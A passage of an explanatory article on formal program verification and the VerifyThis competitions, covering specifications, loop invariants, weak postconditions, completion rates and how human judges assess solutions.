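# Human-judged verification challenges such as VerifyThis, and why they resist automation

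## What does a machine-checked proof of a program establish?

VerifyThis is a series of competitions in program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what people want it to do. The first event took place in Turin in October 2011. Each team gets a problem in ordinary language, writes a formal specification of what a correct program must do, and uses software to help prove that a program meets it. Software can confirm that the proof is valid, but people judge the entries because a valid proof leaves many questions unanswered.

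Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on some inputs and checking the results, which leaves all other inputs untested. A proof covers every input. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (Lucio, 2017) lists the seL4 operating-system kernel, Line 14 of the Paris Métro and the storm surge barrier at Rotterdam among the large systems built with such methods. But a proof shows only that a program meets a statement that somebody has to write, not that the program is correct in an absolute sense.

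### Specifications

The basic notation comes from Tony Hoare (1969), who wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true when program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. He credited the approach largely to Robert Floyd, who had worked it out for flowcharts. P is the precondition, which the program may assume, and R is the postcondition, which must hold at the end. Together they form a specification, a statement of what the program must do, written in a formal language that a verification tool can read. The intent is what the people who set the task want, whether or not they have put it into words. A specification is adequate if it matches the intent.

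*Getting Started with Dafny*, the official guide to the programming language and verifier Dafny, gives the example of a procedure that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as *more* and x − y as *less*. The postcondition is *less* < x < *more*. Dafny rejects this because y might be zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition y > 0, the proof goes through. Whoever calls the procedure is now responsible for making sure that y is positive, and the programmer who writes the procedure can rely on it.

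### From annotated code to logic

A verifier such as Dafny or Why3 works on annotated code, which is program text that includes the specification and some hints. The verifier translates this code into verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. Dafny does this through an intermediate language called Boogie, as Lucio describes, and passes the formulas to the solver Z3. Z3 looks for values that would make a formula false and reports success when it has shown that there are none. In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, the user builds the proof and the assistant checks each step. Both kinds of tool can be called proof checkers.

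A verifier's acceptance of a program is easier to interpret than a rejection. According to the Dafny guide, a rejection can mean that the code and specification disagree, or only that the verifier failed to find a proof that exists.

Loops are where the user usually has to help. The number of passes through a loop often depends on the input, so the verifier cannot simply go through them one by one. The user therefore supplies a loop invariant, a property that holds before and after every pass. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, give two conditions for it. The first steps of the program must make the invariant true before the loop begins (initiation). And if the invariant holds before a pass, it must hold again after that pass (consecution). In symbols, with I for the invariant and braces around the assertions, as is now usual:

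```
{P} Setup {I}      {I and not Exit} Body {I}
--------------------------------------------
        {P} the whole loop {I and Exit}
```

If both claims above the line are true, so is the claim below it. This is ordinary mathematical induction on the number of passes through the loop. When the loop stops, the invariant and the exit condition both hold, and the postcondition has to follow from them.

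Course slides from the University of Washington show how a verifier applies the rule mechanically, using a few finite checks to cover any number of passes through the loop. It first checks that the invariant holds on entry to the loop. Then it discards everything it has recorded about the variables that the loop changes, assumes only the invariant and the loop condition, works through the body once, and checks that the invariant still holds. For the code after the loop, it assumes that the invariant holds and the loop condition is false.

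So far this proves only that *if* the loop stops, the result is right. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, and a loop that runs forever satisfies it for every postcondition. To exclude such loops, the user names a variant, typically a whole number that gets smaller with each pass and cannot drop below zero. A proof that includes termination gives total correctness.

### Maximum by elimination

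The opening problem at Turin, described in *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011* (Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2012), involves all of these parts. The teams received a short program that takes a non-empty array of whole numbers (a row of values, numbered from position 0) and returns a position. They had to verify that no element in the array is larger than the one at that position.

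```
x := 0
y := length(a) - 1
while x ≠ y:
    if a[x] ≤ a[y] then x := x + 1
    else                y := y - 1
return x
```

Two markers start at the two ends of the array. Each pass compares the elements under them and moves the marker with the smaller element inward, which eliminates one position. If the elements are equal, x moves. The organisers picked this program partly because it never stores a "largest element so far", so the invariant has to be about the positions that remain.

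Filliâtre, in *Find the maximal element in an array*, gives a complete solution for the verifier Why3. In slightly plainer notation, with r for the returned position, his specification is:

```
requires  length(a) > 0
ensures   0 ≤ r < length(a)
ensures   a[i] ≤ a[r]  for every position i in the array
```

"Requires" marks the precondition and "ensures" the postcondition. The precondition is no formality. With an empty array, y would start at −1, the markers would differ, and the program would at once try to read an element that is not there. Filliâtre's solution has two invariants, one for the range of the markers and one for the positions that have dropped out:

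```
range:        0 ≤ x ≤ y < length(a)
elimination:  a[i] ≤ a[x] or a[i] ≤ a[y]
              for every position i before x or after y
```

On the array [3, 9, 4, 7, 2] the program runs as follows.

| Passes done | x | y | a[x] | a[y] | Values eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2, 3, 7 |
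| 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 2, 3, 7, 4 |

It returns position 1, which holds the 9. In every row, each eliminated value is no larger than at least one of the two elements under the markers. The "or" in the elimination invariant is essential because the 7, which is gone after the third pass, is smaller than 9 but larger than 4. The team that used KeY, a verifier for Java, found this hard to get right and had at first expected both inequalities always to hold.

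The table covers one array. The proof has to cover all of them, and it is short enough to do by hand.

Before the first pass, x is 0 and y is the last position. The array is not empty, so the range invariant holds. No position lies outside the markers, so the elimination invariant holds trivially.

*During a pass*, x and y differ, so x < y, and moving either marker one step keeps x ≤ y. Suppose a[x] ≤ a[y], so that x moves. The value x leaves behind is at most a[y], and y stays where it is. Any value eliminated earlier was at most a[x] or at most a[y], so it is also at most a[y]. The elimination invariant therefore still holds. If a[x] > a[y], the same argument works with the markers exchanged.

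When the loop stops, x = y, so the two halves of the "or" are the same inequality, a[i] ≤ a[x]. It holds for every position other than x, and trivially for x itself. The program returns x, so this is the postcondition. The loop must stop because y − x falls by one with each pass and never goes below zero.

Four of the six teams at Turin completed this proof, and the variety of their invariants surprised the organisers. The team using the verifier KIV, for instance, wrote that some position between the markers holds the maximum of the whole array. Furia and colleagues use a similar invariant for the same loop, namely that the maximum between the markers equals the maximum of the array. Their invariant is shorter than Filliâtre's, but the verifier must be given a definition of "maximum" and a couple of facts about it.

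The teams could safely use this freedom because the proof fails if an invariant is false at some point or too weak to imply the postcondition. The checker cannot catch a bad postcondition this way, because it has nothing to compare the postcondition with. According to the Dafny guide, Dafny proves that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

The checker certified that, for every non-empty array, the program stops and returns a valid position, and that no element is larger than the one at that position. This matches what the organisers wanted. Another team ran the same program through AProVE, a tool that proves only termination, and got a proof in under five seconds. That proof would hold equally well for a version of the loop that found the minimum. The meaning of "whole number" can also differ between proofs. KeY's proof accounted for possible overflow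 in Java's integers, while the KIV team's contest solution used the mathematical natural numbers, which have no upper limit.

### A specification that is too weak

Suppose now that the task is to sort an array in ascending order, and that a team writes this postcondition:

```
ensures  a[i] ≤ a[j]  whenever i < j
```

A specification that requires only that each element be no greater than the next does define "sorted", but a program can meet it by overwriting every element with zero. This program turns [3, 9, 4, 7, 2] into [0, 0, 0, 0, 0], which is in order because 0 ≤ 0. The invariant is easy ("everything before the current position is zero"), the proof is valid, and any sound verifier should accept it. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington slide for students, has a variant that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array.

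The checker correctly certified that the array ends up in ascending order, whatever it contained before. But the postcondition does not mention the original contents, so no proof of it could show how the output relates to the input. The specification is too weak, meaning that some wrong program satisfies it.

The standard repair is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that no value appear or vanish would be too weak, because a program could then turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2]. With both the ordering and permutation requirements, the zero-writing program fails on any array that contains a nonzero value. A given collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement, so the specification allows only one output for each input. If a program passes, the checker certifies that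 it produces that output for every input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm on lists of natural numbers in this way and splits the correctness proof into a permutation part and an ordering part.

Whether the repaired specification is good enough still depends on what the user needs. Suppose someone wants to sort an alphabetical list of people by age. Two people aged forty can now appear in either order, because both results are ascending permutations. A user who expects people of the same age to stay in alphabetical order wants a stable sort, and for this user the specification is again too weak. Adding stability to the postcondition would make it too strong for a user who does not care about ties, because some programs that are correct for that user would fail it. The text of the specification is the same for both users, so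 reading it more closely will not show whether it is good enough.

Practitioners sometimes choose not to prove the permutation half. AdaCore's *I can’t believe that I can prove that it can sort* (2022) follows two programmers as they verify a sorting algorithm in SPARK, a version of the Ada language made for proofs. Their first successful proof covered only arrays of five elements, and the prover failed at ten. The final proof covers arrays of any length, but only the ordering. For the permutation half they rely on reading the code, which changes the array only by swapping two elements at a time. They think a formal proof of it would take a lot of work and add little assurance. Their argument is sensible, but it rests on two people reading the program, and a customer told only that the program was "proved" would not know that.

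Other omissions are accidental. The second problem at Turin was to find the largest value in a tree, a branching data structure. Bormer and colleagues report that two teams proved only that the result is at least as large as every value in the tree, leaving out the requirement that it be in the tree. A program that always returned some enormous number could have met the same postcondition. The Dafny team had forgotten the clause in the rush, and when they added it later, Dafny verified their program without further changes. The Why3 team had made a mistake in its definition of "is in the tree" and could not prove the fuller statement in time. Both teams' programs were correct, but the proofs established less than the task required. On the third problem, which was to find two values that each occur twice in an array, the KIV team misread the task and first verified a program that finds the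 positions of one repeated value. The proof was valid, and the team noticed the misreading only afterwards.

A verifier can expose a weak specification when it checks code that relies on the missing part. The Dafny guide specifies an absolute-value procedure only by requiring that the result is not negative, a condition that a procedure always returning 0 would also meet. If other code calls the procedure on 3 and relies on getting 3 back, the proof of the calling code fails, because Dafny uses only a procedure's postcondition when it verifies callers. In a large system, some missing clauses will be found this way, but a contest problem often has no callers.

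### Solving, checking, judging

A verification challenge involves three separate jobs. Solving it means producing the specification, the invariants and whatever else the proof needs, along with the program if the organisers have not supplied one. Checking means confirming that the program meets the specification. People can do this on paper, as with the loop above, but in these contests the proof checker does it. Judging means deciding whether the specification is adequate.

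*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which the only hard part is judging which specification is right. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping the repeated number entirely. Each reading has a clear specification and is easy to program, and a proof checker would accept either program with its own specification. Only the user can say which reading is right, and Lahiri takes this to be true of specifications in general.

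Most contests between verification tools avoid the problem by fixing the property in advance. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes SV-COMP, a competition for automatic tools, as using C programs with preset safety properties. The organisers of such a contest can run all the tools as a batch job and work out the winner from numbers such as successes and running times. People still have to choose the properties, but they do so once, before the start, for all entrants. Some tests for AI systems follow the same pattern. DafnyBench and VerusBench start from a formal specification, whereas VerifyThisBench, which is built from old VerifyThis problems, requires the AI model to write one.

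At VerifyThis, teams write the specification as part of their answer. *On the Organisation of Program Verification Competitions*, by Huisman, Klebanov and Monahan, who organised the Turin event, describes contests of this type as ones in which participants themselves formalise a requirement they receive informally. In one VerifyThis task, a procedure rearranges an array into the next permutation in a fixed sequence. Teams must verify, among other things, that when the procedure returns "true" the array has become the next permutation, and that when it returns "false" the array is unchanged and was the last one. A reader with an example can understand "next" and "last", but a verifier needs definitions. Each team writes its own, and a team that gets one slightly wrong may still be able to prove everything that follows.

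Ernst, Huisman and colleagues write in *VerifyThis* that establishing whether a solution formalises the requirements adequately is "highly non-trivial". The judge has to understand both the tool's specification language and what a proof in that tool implies. At Turin, six teams used six different tools, so two adequate specifications of the same task could look quite different.

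## How does the onsite VerifyThis competition work, and how many teams finish?

The forerunner of the 2011 Turin event was an informal contest that Natarajan Shankar and Peter Müller ran in August 2010 at VSTTE, a conference on verified software, in Edinburgh. Under the rules in VSTTE's *Competition* (2010), teams of up to three people received informal specifications, test cases and pseudo-code (a program outline in no particular programming language). Filliâtre, Paskevich and Stump (2012) report in *The 2nd Verified Software Competition* that teams had two hours for five problems. The team using KeY solved two in that time, and one of its members solved the other three afterwards. The Turin organisers set three problems, which became the usual number.

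VerifyThis took place in Paris in 2012 and at the German research centre Dagstuhl in 2014. Since 2015 it has been part of ETAPS, a yearly group of European software conferences. It did not run in 2013 or 2020, so VerifyThis' *Call for Problems* lists the 2026 event as the fourteenth.

The competition takes a weekend. On the first day, teams of one or two people work on three challenges, usually for 90 minutes each. They may use any programming language and verification tool. When the time is up, each team emails its solution, finished or not, to the organisers, and the judges work from that version. On the second day, the judges interview the teams one by one while the other teams present their solutions to each other.

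Most teams bring a tool they helped to build. In 2019, nine of the thirteen teams did, according to the organisers' report, *VerifyThis 2019* (Dross, Furia and colleagues, 2020). But outsiders also enter. Ernst and colleagues recall a team of bachelor students in Eindhoven who read about the 2016 event, taught themselves the basics of Dafny and took part.

Since 2016, a steering committee has invited a new pair of organisers each year. The two come from different research groups, and at least one must have competed before. Changing organisers keeps one group's taste from shaping every year's problems. It also lets committee members compete, as Marieke Huisman did in 2019.

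### Designing a problem for 90 minutes

Since 2012 the organisers have asked the public for problems. There is an award for those they use, and people who submit problems may still compete. In 2019 only three proposals arrived by the deadline, and one more came late. One of them became the first challenge. The second came from an idea that the 2018 organisers had not used, and the third was a variant of a problem from 2016.

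A good challenge is one that no existing tool can solve without human help. Ernst and colleagues add that it should have a purpose outside verification, so many challenges are simplified pieces of real software. The organisers break each challenge into steps of increasing difficulty, so that newcomers can complete some of it and experts still have enough to do. The first challenge usually involves arrays. The second tends to involve trees or linked lists, in which each item points to the next. Since 2015 the third has typically involved concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time. Many tools cannot handle concurrency, so the organisers always include a version that runs one step at a time. The 2024 challenges still roughly fit this pattern (VerifyThis, 2024). One involved copying an array in shuffled pieces, and another involved sharing a tree of tasks among workers.

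The hardest part of designing the challenges is being fair to very different tools. Some tools are suited to lists and recursion (procedures that call themselves), and others to arrays and loops. If the organisers fixed the data structure or supplied an official formal specification, they would favour the tools that suited it. They therefore leave such details open, and each team chooses a formalisation that works well in its own tool.

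The organisers also try out the problems themselves. In 2019 they wrote trial versions in Python, Dafny, SPARK and Spin (a tool that checks models of concurrent systems) to find out where teams might get stuck and how much would fit into 90 minutes.

### Monotonic segments

For the first challenge of 2019, Nadia Polikarpova suggested the sorting routine of GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The routine cuts its input into rising and falling segments, reverses the falling ones and merges everything into one ordered sequence. The organisers found in trials that the whole routine was too much for one session, so they split it into part A, finding the segments, and part B, the sorting, and advised teams to pick one.

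In part A, a segment counts as monotonic if its elements strictly increase or if they never increase. Two equal neighbours therefore count as falling. The organisers chose this lopsided definition because the first two elements then settle which way a segment has to go. They gave the teams this algorithm, where s is the input and n its length:

```
cut := [0]
x, y := 0, 1
while y < n:
    increasing := s[x] < s[y]
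    while y < n and (s[y-1] < s[y]) = increasing:
        y := y + 1
    add y to the end of cut
    x := y
    y := x + 1
if x < n: add n to the end of cut
```

The result, *cut*, lists the positions where segments start, followed by n. There were three things to prove:

1. The list is not empty, starts with 0, ends with n and stays within those bounds.
2. Every segment is monotonic.
3. The segments are maximal, meaning that if any of them is extended by one element, it stops being monotonic.

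The organisers marked the third task as optional and advanced, but without it the specification is too weak. A program could cut after every element, whatever the input, and still pass the first two tasks, because a one-element segment is trivially monotonic.

The organisers gave no formal definition of maximality. Dross and colleagues write that the teams that got this far had no trouble formalising it, and that they typically stated it twice, once for extending a segment to the right and once for extending it to the left. Read literally, these two conditions cannot always both hold. The algorithm cuts the sequence 1 3 2 into 1 3 | 2, but the second segment can be extended to the left because 3 2 is falling. If the cut comes after the 1 instead, the first segment can be extended to the right. No way of cutting this sequence satisfies both conditions, so any team that proved a leftward condition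 for this algorithm must have stated something weaker than the sentence in the task.

A couple of teams also believed that rising and falling segments must alternate. The mistake is a natural one. A falling segment ends when the next element is larger than the last, so it seems that a rising segment must come next. But the algorithm cuts 6 3 4 2 5 3 7 like this:

```
6 3 | 4 2 | 5 3 | 7
```

The first segment ends because 4 is larger than 3. That rise falls between two segments and belongs to neither. The direction of the new segment depends on the 4 and the 2 after it, so it falls as well. (The 7 on its own counts as either.)

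The main effect of the belief was lost time. The team using the verifier Viper rewrote the algorithm to force the segments to alternate, which complicated the specification. The team did not finish proving that the segments were monotonic or maximal.

Of the thirteen teams, two submitted solutions that the organisers counted as complete and correct. Another came close, five made substantial progress but simplified the problem or skipped maximality, and five got less far. One of the two teams counted as complete, The Refiners, had not finished the proof of maximality, though it had also done most of part B.

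The choice of tool mattered a good deal, despite the organisers' care. The other complete solution came from David Cok, working alone with OpenJML, a verifier for Java. The pseudo-code used arrays and loops, which suited his tool, and he could translate it almost line by line. The two teams using Rocq rewrote the algorithm with lists and recursion, and had to prove that every recursive function terminates. A team working in C with the verifier Frama-C lost time on proofs about separate regions of memory. The team from Eindhoven used a model checker, which automatically explores every state of a finite system. They needed no invariants, but most of their analysis covered only lists of up to four elements.

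### Completion rates

Dross and colleagues give a table of the percentage of teams with a complete solution for each of 21 challenges from seven competitions. They leave out 2014, when the event had a different format.

| Year | First challenge | Second challenge | Third challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 67 | 17 | 50 |
| 2012 | 73 | 9 | 0 |
| 2015 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 2016 | 43 | 7 | 7 |
| 2017 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
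| 2018 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 2019 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The share of teams that finished a challenge ranges from 0% to 73%, with a median of 14%. Only three challenges, all from 2011 or 2012, had a rate of at least 50%. The median falls from 36% for the first challenge of the day to 14% for the second and 7% for the third. The median share of teams with at least a partial solution is higher, at 79%.

These percentages come from small numbers of teams. In 2019, 15% meant two teams, and in 2011 each team counted for 17 percentage points. The figures also cover only about half of the series up to 2024, from which Deng and colleagues collected 41 challenges.

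Completion counts also depend on what the organisers accept as complete. On the 2011 tree problem, two solutions had valid proofs but missed a requirement. Only one of the six teams' solutions counted as complete, so at least one of those two did not.

The rates mainly measure what people can do in about an hour. After the 2019 event, nine teams submitted revised solutions, some much extended. Several finished the concurrent part of the third challenge, which no team had completed on the day without simplifying assumptions. Dross and colleagues think that with practically unlimited time, every team could in principle have produced complete and correct solutions. A rate of 0% therefore does not mean that the tools of the time could not solve the problem. The third challenge involved multiplying a vector by a matrix of mostly zeros. The algorithm was simple, but teams ran out of time on details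 such as proving that the order of additions does not matter, or defining a sum over a collection of numbers, which many tools did not have built in.

### What makes a challenge hard?

Dross and colleagues looked for an answer with a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature of a challenge raises or lowers the completion rate if the other features stay the same. They used eight features:

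- the year
- the position in the day
- the time allowed
- whether the algorithm was concurrent
- the kind of input
- how the output compared with the input
- how the organisers presented the algorithm
- whether the program could modify its input

They treated an effect as definite if the estimate was at least two standard errors away from zero.

They found that challenges had become harder since the early competitions and also got harder over the course of a day. Teams did worse when the organisers only outlined the algorithm, when the algorithm was recursive, when the program could modify its input, and when the challenge involved matrices. Challenges seemed to be easier when the input was a linked list, a tree or a single number. The result for lists and trees surprised the organisers.

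Most of this is weak evidence. A feature with several possible values needs several coefficients. There are six for the seven competitions, four for the five kinds of input, three for the way the algorithm is presented, two for the output and one for each of the other four features. The model therefore estimates at least nineteen coefficients, plus a constant, from only 21 challenges, so it could fit almost any set of completion rates closely. With so little data to spare, two standard errors is also far too low a threshold, and the conventional one would be nearly thirteen.

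Some of the estimates rest on a single challenge. Only one challenge had single numbers as its input (14% of teams completed it, exactly the median), and only one had a linked list (7% completed it). The regression also made sequential algorithms look harder than concurrent ones, which Dross and colleagues suspected was a fluke. In the raw figures, concurrent challenges look harder, with a median completion rate of 7% for the five concurrent challenges and 16% for the sixteen sequential ones.

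More data would not remove every problem, because the organisers adjust the difficulty. Dross and colleagues suggest that organisers who know that trees and linked lists are hard to verify may combine them with simple algorithms. If so, the completion rate reflects this adjustment as well as the difficulty of the data structure. The effect of a challenge's position in the day is easier to believe because it is visible in the table without any regression, but teams tire as the problems get harder, so the table cannot separate the two causes.

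### What do participants gain?

VerifyThis officially aims to bring people in the field together and to evaluate how usable verification tools are. Ernst and colleagues surveyed about 80 past participants and received 16 replies, ten of them from tool developers. All the respondents had enjoyed solving the challenges. The most common and largest benefit they reported was a better understanding of other people's approaches. Ernst and colleagues cite eleven participants on this point, seven of whom had improved their own tools after seeing features of other tools at the competition. Twelve respondents also used at least three old challenges to test their tools.

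People who liked the event were probably more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how the average participant felt. It does give concrete examples of ideas passing from one tool to another. Ernst and colleagues are much less confident about the second aim. A team's result depends on its members' skill and experience as well as on the tool, and the competition cannot easily separate these. Ernst and colleagues do not expect such events to produce statistically sound conclusions about tools soon. The completion rates are limited in the same way, since they also reflect both the teams and their tools.

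### The 2026 competition

VerifyThis returned to Turin on 11 and 12 April 2026. There were 24 teams, according to LMF (2026), a French formal-methods laboratory, compared with thirteen in 2019 and six at the first Turin event. Some of the growth may be due to online participation, which the organisers allowed in the call for participation (Ayoun, 2026, *VerifyThis 2026*). The year before, teams had to travel to Hamilton in Canada.

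Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan won the main prize. The Creusot project, which develops a verifier for the programming language Rust, announced the win as its own. Jourdan had also competed in 2019, using Rocq, and completed none of the three challenges. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* (2026) lists Marco Eilers and Jonáš Fiala as the second-best team. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre won the prize for one-person teams, after winning the main prize alone in 2024. Nicolas Klose won a new prize for the most impressive use of AI. Teams may use AI if they declare it.

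Two teams shared the student prize. Alexander Stekelenburg and Ömer Şakar competed under the name of VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs. Vladimir Gladshtein and Vitaly Kurin used Velvet, according to their research group, Verse Lab. Both helped develop the tool, which runs inside the proof assistant Lean. According to NUS Computing's *Associate Professor Ilya Sergey and Team Win Distinguished Paper Award at CAV* (2026), Velvet proves most things automatically, and when it fails, the user can see what is left to prove and finish the proof by hand. Lean then checks the whole proof, so users do not have to trust Velvet's code.

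## How do the judges decide, and why do they use no fixed score?

The judges at VerifyThis assess solutions for correctness, completeness and elegance. Ayoun lists these criteria in the 2026 call for participation, and the judges at Edinburgh already used them in 2010. A proof checker can establish only part of correctness, so the judges assess everything else by reading the solutions and talking to the people who wrote them.

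### From submission to prizes

At the first two contests, in Edinburgh and Turin, the judges read the submissions on their own, presented their comments at the conference and named no winner. The organisers introduced interviews in Paris in 2012. *VerifyThis 2012* (Huisman, Klebanov and Monahan, 2015) recommends interviews for any onsite competition, because the judges could ask about anything they had not understood.

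The judges assess only what a team submits on time. Some teams finish a challenge in the break that follows and send a second version, which Ernst and colleagues describe as a kind of evidence of how close the team was to finishing.

Each team then fills in a form about its own work, an idea that Ernst and colleagues proposed and the 2019 organisers adopted. According to Dross and colleagues, the organisers asked whether the program differed from the pseudo-code, whether the specification covered properties such as memory safety (the program never touches memory it should not), and whether the proof relied on simplifying assumptions. They also asked how much human effort the solution had taken and how long the team would need to finish it. The form helps because teams tend to talk about what went well. If the judges already have the basic facts about every team, they can use the interview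 for other things.

Each interview lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The team goes through its solutions, explains what it did and did not verify, and says what it found hardest. For the thirteen teams of 2019, that adds up to 4 to 6.5 hours. Many judges do not know the tool a team used, and Ernst and colleagues warn that without the team's explanation they might miss aspects of a solution. The 2019 organisers briefly considered merging the interviews with the presentations that teams give to each other, but kept the two separate so that participants could talk freely without the pressure of the competition.

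After the interviews, the judges discuss the solutions in private, using the forms and their notes. In 2019 they awarded six prizes in four categories: best overall team, best student team, most distinguished tool feature and tool used by most teams. They did not rank the remaining teams. Ernst and colleagues write that judges often find it fairly easy to choose a winner and are relieved that they do not have to rank everyone else. However, Huisman, Monahan and colleagues report in *VerifyThis 2018* that the interviews typically lead to a ranking of the solutions to each challenge. In 2022 and 2026, the organisers also announced second places, but no complete ranking.

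### What the judges ask

For correctness, the 2018 judges asked whether the formalisation was adequate, whether proofs fully supported it, and whether the team had found any bugs in the code. For completeness, they asked whether the team had solved all the tasks and covered all the required aspects, what it had assumed, and whether it had proved termination. Ernst and colleagues also ask how much work it would take to finish the solution.

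The two criteria are not always easy to separate. One challenge in 2012 was about a program that takes an array and two positions in it, and returns the length of the longest common prefix, the longest run of elements that is the same from both positions onward. In [7, 8, 8, 6], the runs starting at positions 1 and 2 agree on one element (8) and then differ (8 and 6), so the answer is 1. Two of the eleven solutions required only that the elements match up to the returned length, not that this length be the longest possible, so a program that always returns 0 would satisfy them. The organisers counted eight solutions as correct and complete and two as correct but partial, presumably these two. They seem to have treated the omission as a lack of completeness, but under the 2018 questions it could equally count against correctness, because the formalisation was not adequate.

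Most of the other teams expressed "longest" indirectly, by requiring that the common prefix stop at the end of the array or that the next two elements differ. The judges have to work out that this rules out a longer common prefix, because a longer one would have to include those two elements. One team using Why3 spared them this step by also proving that no longer common prefix exists. Huisman and colleagues call this version the closest to the text of the task.

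Elegance is mainly about how easily someone else can understand the solution. The 2018 judges asked whether they could follow a submission without a demonstration. One of that year's challenges was a gap buffer, which stores an editor's text in an array with an unused stretch at the cursor, so that typing a letter does not require moving the rest of the text. The organisers suggested describing the buffer's operations by their effect on the text, treated as one continuous sequence, but some teams' specifications still showed the gap. Those specifications could be correct, but somebody using them to write an editor would always have to think about the gap. The organisers preferred a Dafny solution that defined the text in one line, as the part before the gap followed by the part after it.

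Ernst and colleagues write that elegance counts for much less than correctness and completeness and may break ties. The judges generally do not mark a team down for needing many loop invariants or other hints, since the team has already spent time writing them. In 2018, the judges also considered how much the tool did automatically, whether the techniques were new, and how the team had divided its time between programming, specifying and proving.

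Some of these questions are about the tool and others about its users. In their early paper on organising such contests, Huisman and colleagues recommended considering the team's experience and the tool's maturity. *VSComp 2014* (Shankar, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) quotes Huisman's co-author Vladimir Klebanov, who compared the related VSComp contests to a Formula One race, which tests the car and the driver together.

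### Equivalent definitions can need different proofs

Dross and colleagues used no fixed scoring in 2019 because they had to compare very different approaches to the same problem. They argue that even objectively defined criteria may not be comparable between teams. For correctness, the choice of specification can make the proof much easier or harder.

Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to say that an array is sorted:

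```
neighbours:  a[i] ≤ a[i+1]   for every position i except the last
all pairs:   a[i] ≤ a[j]     whenever i < j
```

The same arrays satisfy both versions. The all-pairs version implies the neighbour version by taking j to be i + 1. Proving the all-pairs version from the neighbour version requires the chain a[i] ≤ a[i+1] ≤ … ≤ a[j]. Its length depends on i and j, so the proof requires induction, which the user may have to set up.

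Suppose a team has to verify binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly discarding half of it. To find 8 in [2, 3, 4, 7, 9], the program looks at the middle element, 4. Since 4 is less than 8, it discards the 4 and everything before it. The team has to prove that none of the discarded elements is 8. With the all-pairs version this takes one step, because it states that every earlier element is at most 4. With the neighbour version, the team first has to prove that fact by induction. If the task is to produce a sorted array, the neighbour version may be better, since the team has to compare each element only with the next.

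Suppose one team chooses the neighbour version for binary search and runs out of time, while another chooses the all-pairs version and finishes. Their specifications are equally adequate, but a score based on finished proofs would put the second team far ahead. The judges might agree with that ranking, since choosing a convenient definition is part of the skill. But the second team may have chosen it by luck, or because its tool's library happened to contain it. Ernst and colleagues note that even the order in which a user writes several conditions can significantly affect the tool.

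For less familiar properties, the definitions vary more. In another 2018 challenge, an algorithm counts the ways to lay a row of fifty red and black tiles if red tiles must come in blocks of at least three. Each team had to define a valid row. Some defined it tile by tile, requiring every red tile to have a red tile on each side, two red tiles directly to its left, or two directly to its right. Others described how to extend a shorter valid row, and some built up the set of valid rows much as the algorithm does. The tile-by-tile definition is easy to compare with the rule in the task. A definition that follows the algorithm probably makes the proof easier, but it could repeat a mistake in the reasoning behind the algorithm, and the proof would not reveal it.

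No team on site completed this challenge, so the judges had to compare partial solutions. Several teams had written a full specification but only part of the proof. The team using CIVL, a tool that explores a program's possible runs automatically, had proved that the algorithm's three categories of valid rows do not overlap, which helps to show that the algorithm counts no row twice. Such a proof is hard to weigh against a specification. To use a formula, the organisers would have to decide the relative points for each before they knew what the teams would produce.

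### What counts as one step?

Two proofs of the same sentence can also differ in what they establish about the real program, because each tool works with its own model of how programs run. The third challenge of 2018 is a good example. It was about a lock, which makes sure that only one thread (one of several parts of a program running at the same time) uses some shared resource. Threads that want the lock queue up in N numbered slots. In outline, the algorithm is:

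```
acquire:
    slot := next mod N, and add 1 to next    (one indivisible step)
    wait until pass[slot] is true

release:
    pass[slot] := false
    pass[(slot + 1) mod N] := true
```

At the start, *next* is 0 and only slot 0 is true. The teams had to prove that two threads never hold the lock at once, that threads get it in the order they requested it, and that every thread that requests it eventually gets it.

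Some teams described the whole system as a set of states with steps between them, so they had to decide which actions count as a single step. The KeY and Isabelle teams gave each thread three states, just enough for it to be idle, waiting or holding the lock. With three states, releasing the lock is a single step, although the program does it in two lines. The Viper team used four states per thread and the Why3 team seven.

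To see why this matters, suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the two lines of *release*, so that a thread opens the next slot before closing its own. With three threads, A, B and C, and three slots, the following can happen:

| What happens | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Holding the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets slot 0 and enters, B and C wait in slots 1 and 2 | true | false | false | A |
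| A starts its release, opens slot 1 and pauses, B enters | true | true | false | B |
| B opens slot 2 and closes slot 1, C enters | true | false | true | C |
| B asks for the lock again and gets slot 0, which is still open | true | false | true | B and C |

Two threads now hold the lock, so the swapped program is wrong. If the model treats release as one step, A can never pause halfway, and a proof that the lock is safe would also succeed for the swapped program. The organisers' program has the lines in the right order and is safe, but the proof in the coarse model gives less assurance of this because that proof could not have exposed the mistake.

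Only two of the submitted solutions proved that the lock is safe in general, one with VerCors and one with Why3. The CIVL team proved both safety and the right order, but only for a limited number of threads. Both teams using VerCors had added extra locking to the program, so the algorithm they verified differed slightly from the one in the task. Ernst and colleagues say that judges can discover such details only by talking with the participants. They give this challenge as their example, with questions for the team about how fine-grained the tool's model of concurrency is and how its basic operations for coordinating threads work.

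### The contest with points

The organisers of the VSTTE 2012 contest did use a formula. The contest ran online for 48 hours in November 2011, and Filliâtre and colleagues received entries from 29 teams. The five problems were worth a total of 600 points.

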